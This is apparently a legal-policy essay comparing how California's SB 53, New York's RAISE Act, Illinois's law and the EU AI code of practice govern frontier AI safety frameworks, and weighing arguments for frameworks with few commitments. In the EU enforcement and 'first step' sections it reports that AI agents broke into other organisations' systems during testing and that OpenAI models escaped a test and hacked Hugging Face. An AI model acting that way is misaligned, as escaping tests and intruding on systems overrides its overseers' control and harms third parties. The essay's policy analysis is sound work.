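SB 53 doesn't define "material" or set any standard for the justification, and it doesn't prohibit a developer from weakening its commitments. A company could lawfully replace a promise to halt development with a promise to consider halting, and explain that none of its competitors had promised to halt, though that explanation might embarrass it.

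The statute also leaves unclear which framework a company must follow during the 30 days it has to publish a change. Suppose a company has promised not to release a dangerous model until an outside team has tried and failed to get past its filter, and the team gets past it. The company deletes the promise on Monday, releases the model on Tuesday and publishes the new framework four weeks later. It could argue that on Tuesday it was complying with the new framework, which was already in force. The Attorney General could reply that a developer must comply with the framework it has published, which on Tuesday was still the old one. The second argument seems better, because the duties to publish and to comply apply to the same document.

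Such a company would find it hard to hide the change in any case. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. The company would have to either omit the broken promise from that report or explain it.

However, the public might not see the whole framework. A developer may redact what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A framework could therefore specify mitigations, such as protections for the company's model weights, that only the company and an investigator could read.

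### False and misleading statements

SB 53 has a further rule that applies however little a framework promises. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is implementing and complying with its framework. (Smaller frontier developers are subject to the first of these bans, but the section on civil penalties covers only large ones.)

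The ban on misleading statements about risk management would also apply to statements outside the framework, such as those in a blog post, an interview or testimony to a legislature. If a company with a thin framework claimed elsewhere that its models could not help anyone make a biological weapon, the Attorney General could sue over the claim.

An exception covers a developer's statement if it was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". A statement by an executive who sincerely believed that a safeguard was working, but had ignored a report that it was not, would probably fail the second condition. The committee's September analysis lists this exception among the concessions to opponents.

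How much the rule adds depends on what the company chooses to claim. "We filter every answer for biological weapons content" is false if the filter was off for a week, but "We apply appropriate safeguards" is much harder to prove false. Even stating a model's tier can be false, if a company announces that the model is in Tier 2 when its own tests put it in Tier 3. But because the rule only prohibits misleading accounts, a company can avoid most of the risk by giving a short account.

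### New York's request for detail

New York's amended RAISE Act repeats California's ten matters almost word for word but introduces them differently. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a framework to describe "in detail how" the developer "handles" each of them.

Both changes suggest that the law requires a more concrete document. "Handles" refers to what a company does, whereas "approaches" could cover a general outlook. A court could also infer that the changes were deliberate, because the negotiators were working from California's text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed to use much of the California text while keeping several provisions of the original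 bill.

The paragraph listing safeguards that a committee "may" choose from probably brings the tiers-only framework into compliance in California. It is less likely to do so in New York, which requires a more detailed description. But the company could describe the committee's discretion in detail without promising to use any safeguard in future. It could set out who sits on the committee, what evidence the members see, which safeguards they have chosen before and how they weigh costs against risks.

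The original bill would have regulated conduct directly. Lawfare explained that its two main provisions were a duty to write and publish a safety protocol and a separate duty to implement "appropriate" safeguards. The safeguards had to prevent "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. A company with an excellent protocol but poor safeguards would have broken that law.

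Governor Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Her objection has some force, since a company could not have known in advance which safeguards a court would consider appropriate. But the amendment removed the duty instead of making it more specific, and the detail New York now requires is in the company's own document.

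### Illinois and the limits of harmonization

Like California's law, the Illinois Act requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the same ten matters, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. It also defines a framework in the same words, so both readings of SB 53 apply to it too. The Act includes the 30-day rule and the ban on misleading statements, and adds a requirement that developers publish their summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format.

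The audits that begin in 2028 could help settle what the shared wording means. Each year an independent auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the whole section on frameworks, including the list of what a framework must describe. If a framework contained only tiers, the auditor would have to decide whether it complied, even if no Attorney General ever sued over one.

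Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, likewise says all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) cautions that the remaining differences between those two laws may affect companies trying to comply with both.

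The difference between "approaches" and "in detail" probably matters most for what frameworks contain. A company is likely to publish one framework for all three states, since it has little reason to maintain a vaguer version for California. If so, New York's wording will set the level of detail nationwide from January 2027, although only New York's Attorney General could sue a company for giving too little detail.

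| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten matters | "In detail how" the developer "handles" the same matters | Same as California |
| Deadline for publishing a material change | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Independent audit of compliance | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| General power for an agency to make rules | No | Yes | No |
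| Duties a developer can meet by following a designated federal standard | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act, if the federal standard includes comparable audits |

### Whether an agency can require more

SB 53 gives no agency the power to make rules about what a framework contains. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, may adopt regulations that accept federal reporting standards in place of the state's. If California's Attorney General thinks that frameworks are too vague, he or she can only sue under the existing text or ask the legislature to improve it. The engrossed version of Illinois's Act similarly gives the state's emergency management agency tasks such as collecting fees and designating federal standards, but no general power to make rules about frameworks.

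New York differs in that the office in its Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including a requirement to send it frameworks, if it finds that these would help safety and transparency.

The office could plausibly use these powers to define "in detail". A rule might require a framework to list the safeguards the developer currently uses for models at each threshold, or to state that the developer has chosen none. That would make discretionary frameworks much easier to compare. A rule that required a particular safeguard would be harder to defend in court, because the amended Act contains no general duty to mitigate risk for the rule to implement.

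Governor Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", Spangler reported in September (2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The Act's text offers little basis for that, though she may have had new legislation in mind. A rule requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down would fit the new oversight office's powers much better. A California Assembly committee proposed requiring that disclosure in July 2025, but it is not in the enacted SB 53.

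## What the European Union requires a framework to say

Unlike the three state laws, the EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce risk as well as write about it. *Article 55* of the Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" that could come from its development, release or use. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. If a company found that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and released it without safeguards, it would probably break the Act, even if it had been honest about its plans.

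Article 55 doesn't mention safety frameworks. The requirement to have one comes from the voluntary code of practice. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter describe it as "a way of complying" with the Act's duties on systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company that signs can still be found in breach of the law. Under Article 55, a company that doesn't sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It doesn't need a framework, but it needs other evidence that it assesses and mitigates the risks.

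A company may not gain much by declining to sign the code. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers before the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these duties), writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies either to sign the code or to comply with its chapters in another way. If that is right, the Office will compare non-signatories with the code anyway.

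The European Commission says "most of the relevant providers" have signed. By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### What a signatory must write down

The chapter consists of ten commitments, which it divides into numbered measures. Under Commitment 1, a signatory adopts a "state-of-the-art" framework. Measure 1.1 requires a general description of how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk, along with:

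- the points in a model's life at which the company will run quick additional evaluations, and why it chose them;
- its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including its risk tiers;
- a "high-level description" of the safety and security mitigations it would need at each tier;
- estimates of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached;
- whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead;
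- who is responsible for managing the risks;
- how it will update the framework.

The code differs most from California's SB 53 in point 2(b) of the measure, which requires a company to describe the mitigations that it "would need to implement once each systemic risk tier is reached", whereas SB 53 requires it to describe its approach to mitigation. Several of the 2025 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored would have failed to meet point 2(b).

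The code doesn't define "high-level", so it is unclear how much detail the description needs. A template framework from METR (2025) has sections on resources, risk culture and record keeping, none of which appears in the list above. METR therefore seems to read the general part of Measure 1.1 as covering most of the chapter. A framework written on that reading would be longer, but not necessarily more precise about safeguards.

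A signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. Each update needs a changelog explaining what the company changed and why. At least once a year after release, the company must review whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, including "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence".

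The public may see much less. Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish only a summary of its framework, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The company can also remove commercially sensitive information. As in California, the public may therefore never see some of the mitigations in a framework.

### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Commitment 2 requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. Cyber offence includes helping human attackers, which SB 53's cyberattack route does not cover. Under Commitment 3, the signatory evaluates the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm from each risk. The estimate can be a number or just a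 word such as "moderate".

Measure 4.1 requires a company to set tiers for each of the four risks. The company has to define them by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. If the model reaches the top tier, the company therefore has to add another. For other risks, a company can use different criteria if tiers would be unsuitable.

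A threshold such as a one-in-ten chance that a novice could make a biological weapon would probably count as measurable in principle. "Meaningful uplift" might not, unless the company also explained which test it would use and what result would count as meaningful.

The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why this method keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, for instance in case its tests missed some of the model's abilities or users get around its safeguards. But the code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. One company could set a limit of a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster each year, and another could accept any risk it rated "moderate". Each would have to defend its choice.

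Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations, and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

On paper this is firmer than most companies' own policies, in which they say they "may consider" pausing. It covers development as well as release, and has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful (though a company might try to write one into its criteria for acceptable risk). But a company has to halt only if it itself concludes that the risk is unacceptable, so a model can reach a high tier and still go ahead if the company thinks its safeguards are good enough.

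### How much "appropriate" leaves open

Commitment 5 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations, including ones "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" such as jailbreaking. The code gives examples, including filtering inputs and outputs and giving vetted users access first, but none is compulsory.

"Appropriate" has a more definite meaning in the code than in a company's own framework, because the code's glossary defines it. A mitigation is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something better. Best practice means whatever AI providers accept as working best at the time. A company whose filters were far worse than its competitors' would therefore struggle to call them appropriate. If every company's filters were poor, best practice would be poor too. However, the code's introduction says that appropriate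 measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, which the glossary places beyond best practice.

The code is more specific about security. Under Measure 6.1, a company must set a goal for which attackers it will keep out, and the goal has to include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these threats as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and substantial attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Measure 6.2 refers to a list of protections in an appendix, but a company can replace an item with something else that achieves the same objective.

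| Subject | What the code fixes | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four that every signatory must cover | Which others are serious enough to include |
| Tiers | Based on capabilities, measurable, at least one not yet reached | How many there are and where the lines fall |
| Safety mitigations | A high-level description for each tier | Which ones, and how strong |
| Security | A minimum set of attackers and a list of protections | Stronger goals and equivalent substitutes |
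| Acceptable risk | A decision before proceeding, with a safety margin | The level of risk and the size of the margin |

Much of the detail missing from a framework has to appear later, in a separate report on each model. Measures 7.2 and 7.3 require the company to justify in detail why it accepts the risks and to describe all the safety mitigations in place, their limitations, and how they meet the standard in Commitment 5. The company normally has to give the AI Office this report by the time it releases the model.

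The Office should therefore learn exactly which safeguards a company used, but perhaps not until launch. Unlike a strict if-then commitment, the code lets a company promise filters in its framework and wait until just before release to decide how good they need to be.

### Testing the tiers-only framework

The framework that probably fails in California has three tiers for biological weapons and no safeguards. The tiers could satisfy Measure 4.1 for that risk if the tests are good enough and the company's models have not reached the top tier. The company would need to add the forecasts, the other missing contents, and tiers for the other required risks. These additions mostly require more writing.

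The document fails more seriously under point 2(b) of Measure 1.1, because it describes no mitigations for any tier. It also fails the rest of Measure 4.1, since putting a model in Tier 3 doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable. The company could write that models in every tier are acceptable without safeguards, but it would then have to justify releasing a model that could guide an amateur through making a weapon.

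The paragraph that lets a committee choose "appropriate" safeguards would probably make the framework compliant in California, but it probably isn't enough under the code. The code requires a framework to say what the company would need to do, and this paragraph only lists what the company might do, with the same list for every tier.

Signatories accept that the chapter should be read in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A description that would fit any tier equally well does little for that purpose, although the company could reply that a high-level description can be this general and that Commitment 5 itself uses the word "appropriate".

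A short replacement might pass:

> At Tier 2, we will filter requests and answers for biological weapons content. At Tier 3, we will also limit access to vetted users and protect the weights against criminal groups. We will choose the methods when we need them.

The company has now matched mitigations to tiers, so an outsider could check whether a Tier 2 model has a filter. But the text sets no standard for the filter or the vetting, and it doesn't specify what happens if either is late.

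These mitigations are also only partly binding. Measure 1.2 requires a signatory to implement its framework, but the company could decide that vetting was unnecessary and rewrite the Tier 3 entry before release. It would have to explain the change to the AI Office, keep the framework state of the art and still find the risk acceptable. Those conditions are stricter than California's, but the company still makes the first decision.

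A framework without mitigations for each tier could pass in two situations. First, for a risk outside the required four, a company that properly uses criteria other than tiers has no tiers to match with mitigations. Second, a company that hasn't signed the code could use a tiers-only document as evidence that it assesses risk and prove mitigation by other means, such as records of the filters it runs. A company with good safeguards and a thin framework could therefore comply with the Act while falling short of the code.

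### The AI Office's powers

The Commission's enforcement powers over these duties began on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes them as a sequence of increasingly intrusive steps. The Office can demand documents and information, and the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. The Office can also require access to a model to evaluate it. The rules for these evaluations, including the use of independent experts, came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

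The Commission has limited power to order changes. Under RGPD's *Article 93*, it can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. The provision doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission can order mitigation of a systemic risk only if it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern", so it probably can't order a company to add safeguards just because its framework is vague. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", which doesn't expressly require an evaluation or a finding of concern.

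Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to implement mitigations, the Commission can make those commitments binding under Article 93. No state law provides a similar power. A company that promised "appropriate" filters in its framework could therefore become legally obliged to run a specific one.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from an American law firm. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

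The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the EU's AI Act, did not postpone the start of these powers. The European Commission's *Article 93*, part of a consolidated text that marks the amended passages, shows no change to the start of the article. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

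### What the Office has done so far

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks about how a company assesses and mitigates risk, which the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. It has held these talks since 2025 and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. It may well have criticised companies' frameworks in private, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a judgement on any of them.

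The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is the nearest thing to official guidance on what a framework should contain. This October report interprets Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist. It confirms that a framework must describe how the company divides these responsibilities. There seems to be no similar guidance on how specific the mitigations for each tier must be.

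Mätzler reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, and that it asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have faced closer attention because their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing in the summer. The two companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but it judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for more information in November, including how the companies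 had changed their risk assessment and safety practices since the incidents.

Bloomberg reported that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January (described in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

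If the investigations open, they may depend on whether the Act applies to testing. The Act exempts research activities, and lawyers told reporters in October that this could exclude the incidents. The Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, so poor risk assessment during internal research can break the Act. The outcome will also affect frameworks, because the code requires signatories to manage risk from development onwards. If the exemption covers testing, the Commission may have to wait until the company puts the model on the market before it can enforce the part of a framework that covers development.

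## The case that a framework with few commitments is enough

A framework that lets a committee choose the safeguards later is probably lawful in California, but whether it should be is a separate question. People who think such a framework should be enough defend its flexibility. Hardly any of them defend vagueness itself, and many want companies to disclose much more than a vague framework contains.

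### Legislators chose disclosure

The simplest argument is that legislators asked for disclosure, so a company that discloses a flexible approach has done what they asked. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the September 2025 bill "very light-touch" and described transparency "as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". Senator Scott Wiener's July press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, had already presented the bill as a transparency requirement for the largest companies. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the vetoed SB 1047.

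If a company leaves its safeguards to a committee, saying so gives the public accurate information. On this view, a court shouldn't penalise the company for failing to make promises that legislators decided not to require.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 indirectly supports the argument. He complained in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out models by the computation used to train them. The two bills differ more in what they require of companies, which suggests that SB 1047's obligations were part of the reason he vetoed it.

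But legislators can settle for disclosure without believing that it is enough. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that they weakened the bill after lobbying by the tech industry. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026), a critical essay, calls the decision to leave out performance standards "political rather than technical". A court would have to apply the compromise whatever the reasons for it, but those reasons matter more when someone cites the statute as evidence that disclosure keeps people safe.

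Newsom and Senator Scott Wiener also seem to have expected companies to commit to something. Newsom wrote in his veto message that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable", and Wiener said that SB 53 would write the companies' voluntary commitments into law and "ensure greater accountability". And the argument that few commitments are enough works only where legislators asked for little. New York's law requires detail, and the EU code requires companies to describe the mitigations for each tier.

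### The science is changing too fast

A more ambitious argument is that nobody yet knows enough to specify the right safeguards in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, makes this case. It calls methods for evaluating models "nascent and ad hoc" and finds no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do. A threshold for biological weapons depends on that measurement. If a 2025 statute had required filters on any model that gave novices substantial help, companies and regulators could have argued indefinitely about which models it covered.

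Bommasani and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", an idea they take from an earlier international report on AI safety. If governments require mitigations before they have good evidence, the mitigations may prove useless or unnecessary. If governments wait, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave them unprepared. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend policies that produce evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting.

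Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed SB 1047, reached a similar position from a more sceptical starting point. In an email that Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he objected that developers would have to guarantee that their models lacked hazardous capabilities. He wrote that it is very hard to guarantee that nobody will misuse a general-purpose tool.

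That October, Ball wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed with him about SB 1047. They said they shared "deep uncertainty" about where AI was heading, and they preferred transparency because it was "lower-downside" than other regulation. Companies would publish safety cases explaining why they believed their models would not cause a catastrophe. Outside scientists could criticise these, but no regulator would have to approve them.

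Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, later gave an example of how quickly a technical rule can go out of date. SB 1047 would have covered models according to the computation used to train them. In September 2024, the same month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that does better when it spends more computation on each answer. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

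Ball and Ramakrishnan were discussing which developers a law should cover, but the same worry applies to safeguards. A rule requiring filters on a chatbot's answers might do little about an agent that could break into other computers.

Ball has changed jobs since he wrote these pieces. He worked on AI policy in the White House, and OpenAI then hired him to lead a new policy team, according to Dina's *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (2026). Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile, gives his title as Head of Strategic Futures. He made the arguments above before he joined a company that SB 53 regulates, so they can't be dismissed as his employer's line, but what he says about frameworks now deserves more caution.

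The argument from uncertainty is weaker for frameworks than for statutes. Legislators may need years to correct a bad technical rule, but a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. It could write "we currently screen every answer for biological weapons content" and replace the sentence when it finds a better method. It can describe the safeguards it uses today, and promise to keep them until it has something at least as good, without knowing which ones it will want in 2029.

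Ball's objection to guarantees has a similar limit. A company can easily promise to run a filter, even though nobody can guarantee that the filter will stop every attacker.

Bommasani and colleagues don't defend vague frameworks either. They describe the companies' published frameworks as setting thresholds that "will trigger concrete, safety-focused actions", and say that only time will tell whether real accountability follows. They also list three areas in which regulation supported both innovation and public trust: pesticides, building codes and seat belts. In all three, governments did much more than require disclosure. (Engineers did understand fires and car crashes far better than anyone understands advanced AI.)

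Rapid change can also be a reason to choose safeguards early, because some take years to build. Zach Stein-Perlman, who rates companies for AI Lab Watch, made this point about security in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive had predicted human-level AI by 2026, but that the company had no plan for reaching the security it would need by then.

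### Costly triggers distort judgement

Supporters of strict frameworks should probably worry most that a hard trigger could discourage developers from testing their models thoroughly. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that if a law applied only to developers whose models had dangerous properties, developers would have "quite perverse incentives" to avoid looking for those properties. This would be especially harmful because the public depends on the companies for much of what it knows about their models.

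Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, has reported this kind of pressure from inside the company. People at Anthropic generally understood that the next thresholds in the old policy, for weapons and for automating AI research, would require protecting the model's weights against government-backed hackers.

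Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such strong protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. Anyone who judged that a model had reached a threshold would in effect have been deciding that the company had to stop development.

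Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be good enough, but he doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable decision. His account is first-hand, but it is one person's view of one company, and he gave it while defending a change he had led.

This pressure can easily affect decisions when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its model helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. With evidence this unclear, someone who wants to conclude that the risk is not yet high can usually find an honest-sounding reason.

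Fixed requirements can also lead companies to work on the wrong things. Anthropic put a lot of effort into limiting how much data could leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that the focus on a few prominent measures led the company to neglect duller improvements to its general security.

If a framework attaches no burdensome consequence to a test result, staff have less reason to skew the result. A company whose tiers require no mitigations can put a model in Tier 3 and carry on, so it may classify models more honestly than a company that would have to halt its business after doing the same.

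Karnofsky's account also contains the best answer to this argument. He believes that the trigger Anthropic did meet, in 2025, made its models much harder to jailbreak on weapons topics than they would have been without a policy of this kind. This took work from many teams with other priorities, and a public commitment gave people at the company a reason to insist on it. He concludes that a commitment should be ambitious but achievable.

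So Karnofsky objects mainly to promises to halt unless the company achieves something it probably can't. His objection doesn't apply to a promise to run a particular filter, or to a goal like Anthropic's for finding jailbreaks, since missing that goal would not have stopped the company from training models.

Removing the trigger may also just move the pressure from classifying the model to choosing its safeguards. Even if staff can classify a model honestly because the framework requires nothing at any tier, a committee still has to decide whether an expensive filter is "appropriate", and the company saves the same money if the committee says no. The public is better off only if the company publishes the honest classification. Another remedy would be to keep the trigger and have someone outside the company judge whether the model has reached it.

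### Publication creates pressure

Even a document that promises little might change how a company behaves. The Stanford essay describes, but then rejects, the theory that customers and investors punish companies whose disclosures look bad, shareholders and the public demand reform, and companies protect their reputations even when no regulator acts.

Anthropic argues more narrowly that SB 53 ensures that companies' commitments to publish frameworks and model reports "can't be abandoned quietly". Companies had adopted these practices voluntarily and could have dropped them as competition intensified. They can still abandon a commitment publicly, and Anthropic did roughly that two months later, when it rewrote its voluntary policy and explained why.

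Karnofsky offers some evidence that publishing a report affects a company's behavior. Anthropic published a report on the safeguards it activated in May 2025. When staff later considered changing the filters or exempting a customer from them, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. The report didn't prohibit such changes, but having to explain them made people more careful.

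This is probably the best evidence that a document can influence a company without binding it. But the report described particular safeguards, so Anthropic had something specific to explain. If it had said only that it applied "appropriate safeguards", staff could have weakened the filters without having to revise the report. The example therefore supports detailed disclosure more than it supports frameworks with few commitments.

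Customers are unlikely to press a developer for stronger safeguards. A biological attack would mostly harm people who aren't its customers, while a customer whose legitimate research sets off a filter has an immediate reason to complain. Karnofsky lists handling such complaints and requests for exemptions as part of the ordinary work of running the filters.

Staff know much more than customers do, but SB 53 protects only some staff. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the new protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. A protected employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation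 of the law. A framework that promises almost nothing therefore leaves fewer violations to report.

Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* objects that a company has no duty to act on a risk until the risk has caused harm, which leaves the burden on a small group of employees. This is a fair description of a company whose framework requires no safeguards, but it is too strong in general, since a company has to apply any safeguard its framework requires.

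Courts could also put some pressure on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that developers already have a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law, the law on compensation for harm. Someone injured by a model might use the company's framework as evidence of what the company knew and how it planned to respond. A detailed framework would give that person more evidence, so a company's lawyers also have a reason to prefer a short one.

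The Stanford essay's case against disclosure is weaker than it looks. Financial disclosure didn't prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels haven't ended obesity, but each may have reduced the problem, and the essay doesn't estimate how much worse things would have been without them. The essay argues more convincingly that disclosure needs to be paired with enforcement and performance standards. When the risk is catastrophic, public pressure that builds only after an accident may come too late.

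### Enough for good, or enough for now

Few people who make these arguments think that a thin framework will be permanently enough. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* comes closest to that view, praising SB 53's narrowness because it creates "room for experimentation and innovation". But it values the disclosures partly because they give the state the data it needs to deal with risks as they emerge.

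Anthropic defends flexible rules but treats the present ones as a start. In its proposal for a federal law, it asks for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can change as best practices emerge, and it doesn't want legislators to lock in technical methods that may soon stop making sense. *The need for transparency in frontier AI* calls this approach a "practical first step" that could help policymakers decide whether more regulation is warranted.

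Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but said that the law should require more detail about tests and mitigations, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. Anthropic already publishes long reports, so it has a commercial interest in making its rivals do the same. Still, its requests are hard to reconcile with the idea that a page about "appropriate" safeguards is enough.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open what should come next. They think "meaningful transparency requirements of some kind" are justified, and they list stronger options without endorsing them. These range from having a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power. The safety cases that Ball proposed with Kokotajlo would require more than a framework with few commitments does, because it is hard to argue that a dangerous model is safe without describing its safeguards.

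Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building up the evidence. The first-step position therefore supports frameworks with few commitments much better than frameworks with little information. If a company writes that it "may" use filters and never says whether it does, legislators learn almost nothing that would help them write a better law. They would learn far more from a company that promised no particular safeguards but described the ones it used and how often they failed.

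A law meant as a first step also has to leave room for stronger rules later. In August 2026 OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed the law and changed its position after its own models escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is roughly how the first-step argument is supposed to work, although the new evidence came from an accident and not from a framework.

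Congress could prevent the next step by adopting a standard like California's and barring states from going further. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) opposes making SB 53 the national rule, arguing that "mere transparency is insufficient". Someone who accepts thin frameworks only as a temporary compromise has good reason to agree, because such a law could permanently limit what states may require.

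## The case that such a framework leaves nothing to enforce

Critics of California's SB 53 object that a company decides what is in the framework the law requires it to follow. They agree that the company now has a legal duty to follow it. The law is usually praised for making voluntary promises enforceable, and Brookings describes it as replacing a patchwork of self-regulation with "concrete duties and penalties for violations".

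### Promises that nobody made

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote in its November 2025 paper that even if a company finds that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 "contains no requirement to mitigate that risk in any way". The company must withdraw such a model if its framework promises to do so, but a framework that promises only to classify the model obliges the company only to classify it.

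Suppose two companies learn that their models could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. One promised to run a filter but hasn't built it. The other promised that a committee would choose appropriate safeguards, and the committee chose none. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million from the first company but would have a much weaker case against the second, even though the two models are equally dangerous.

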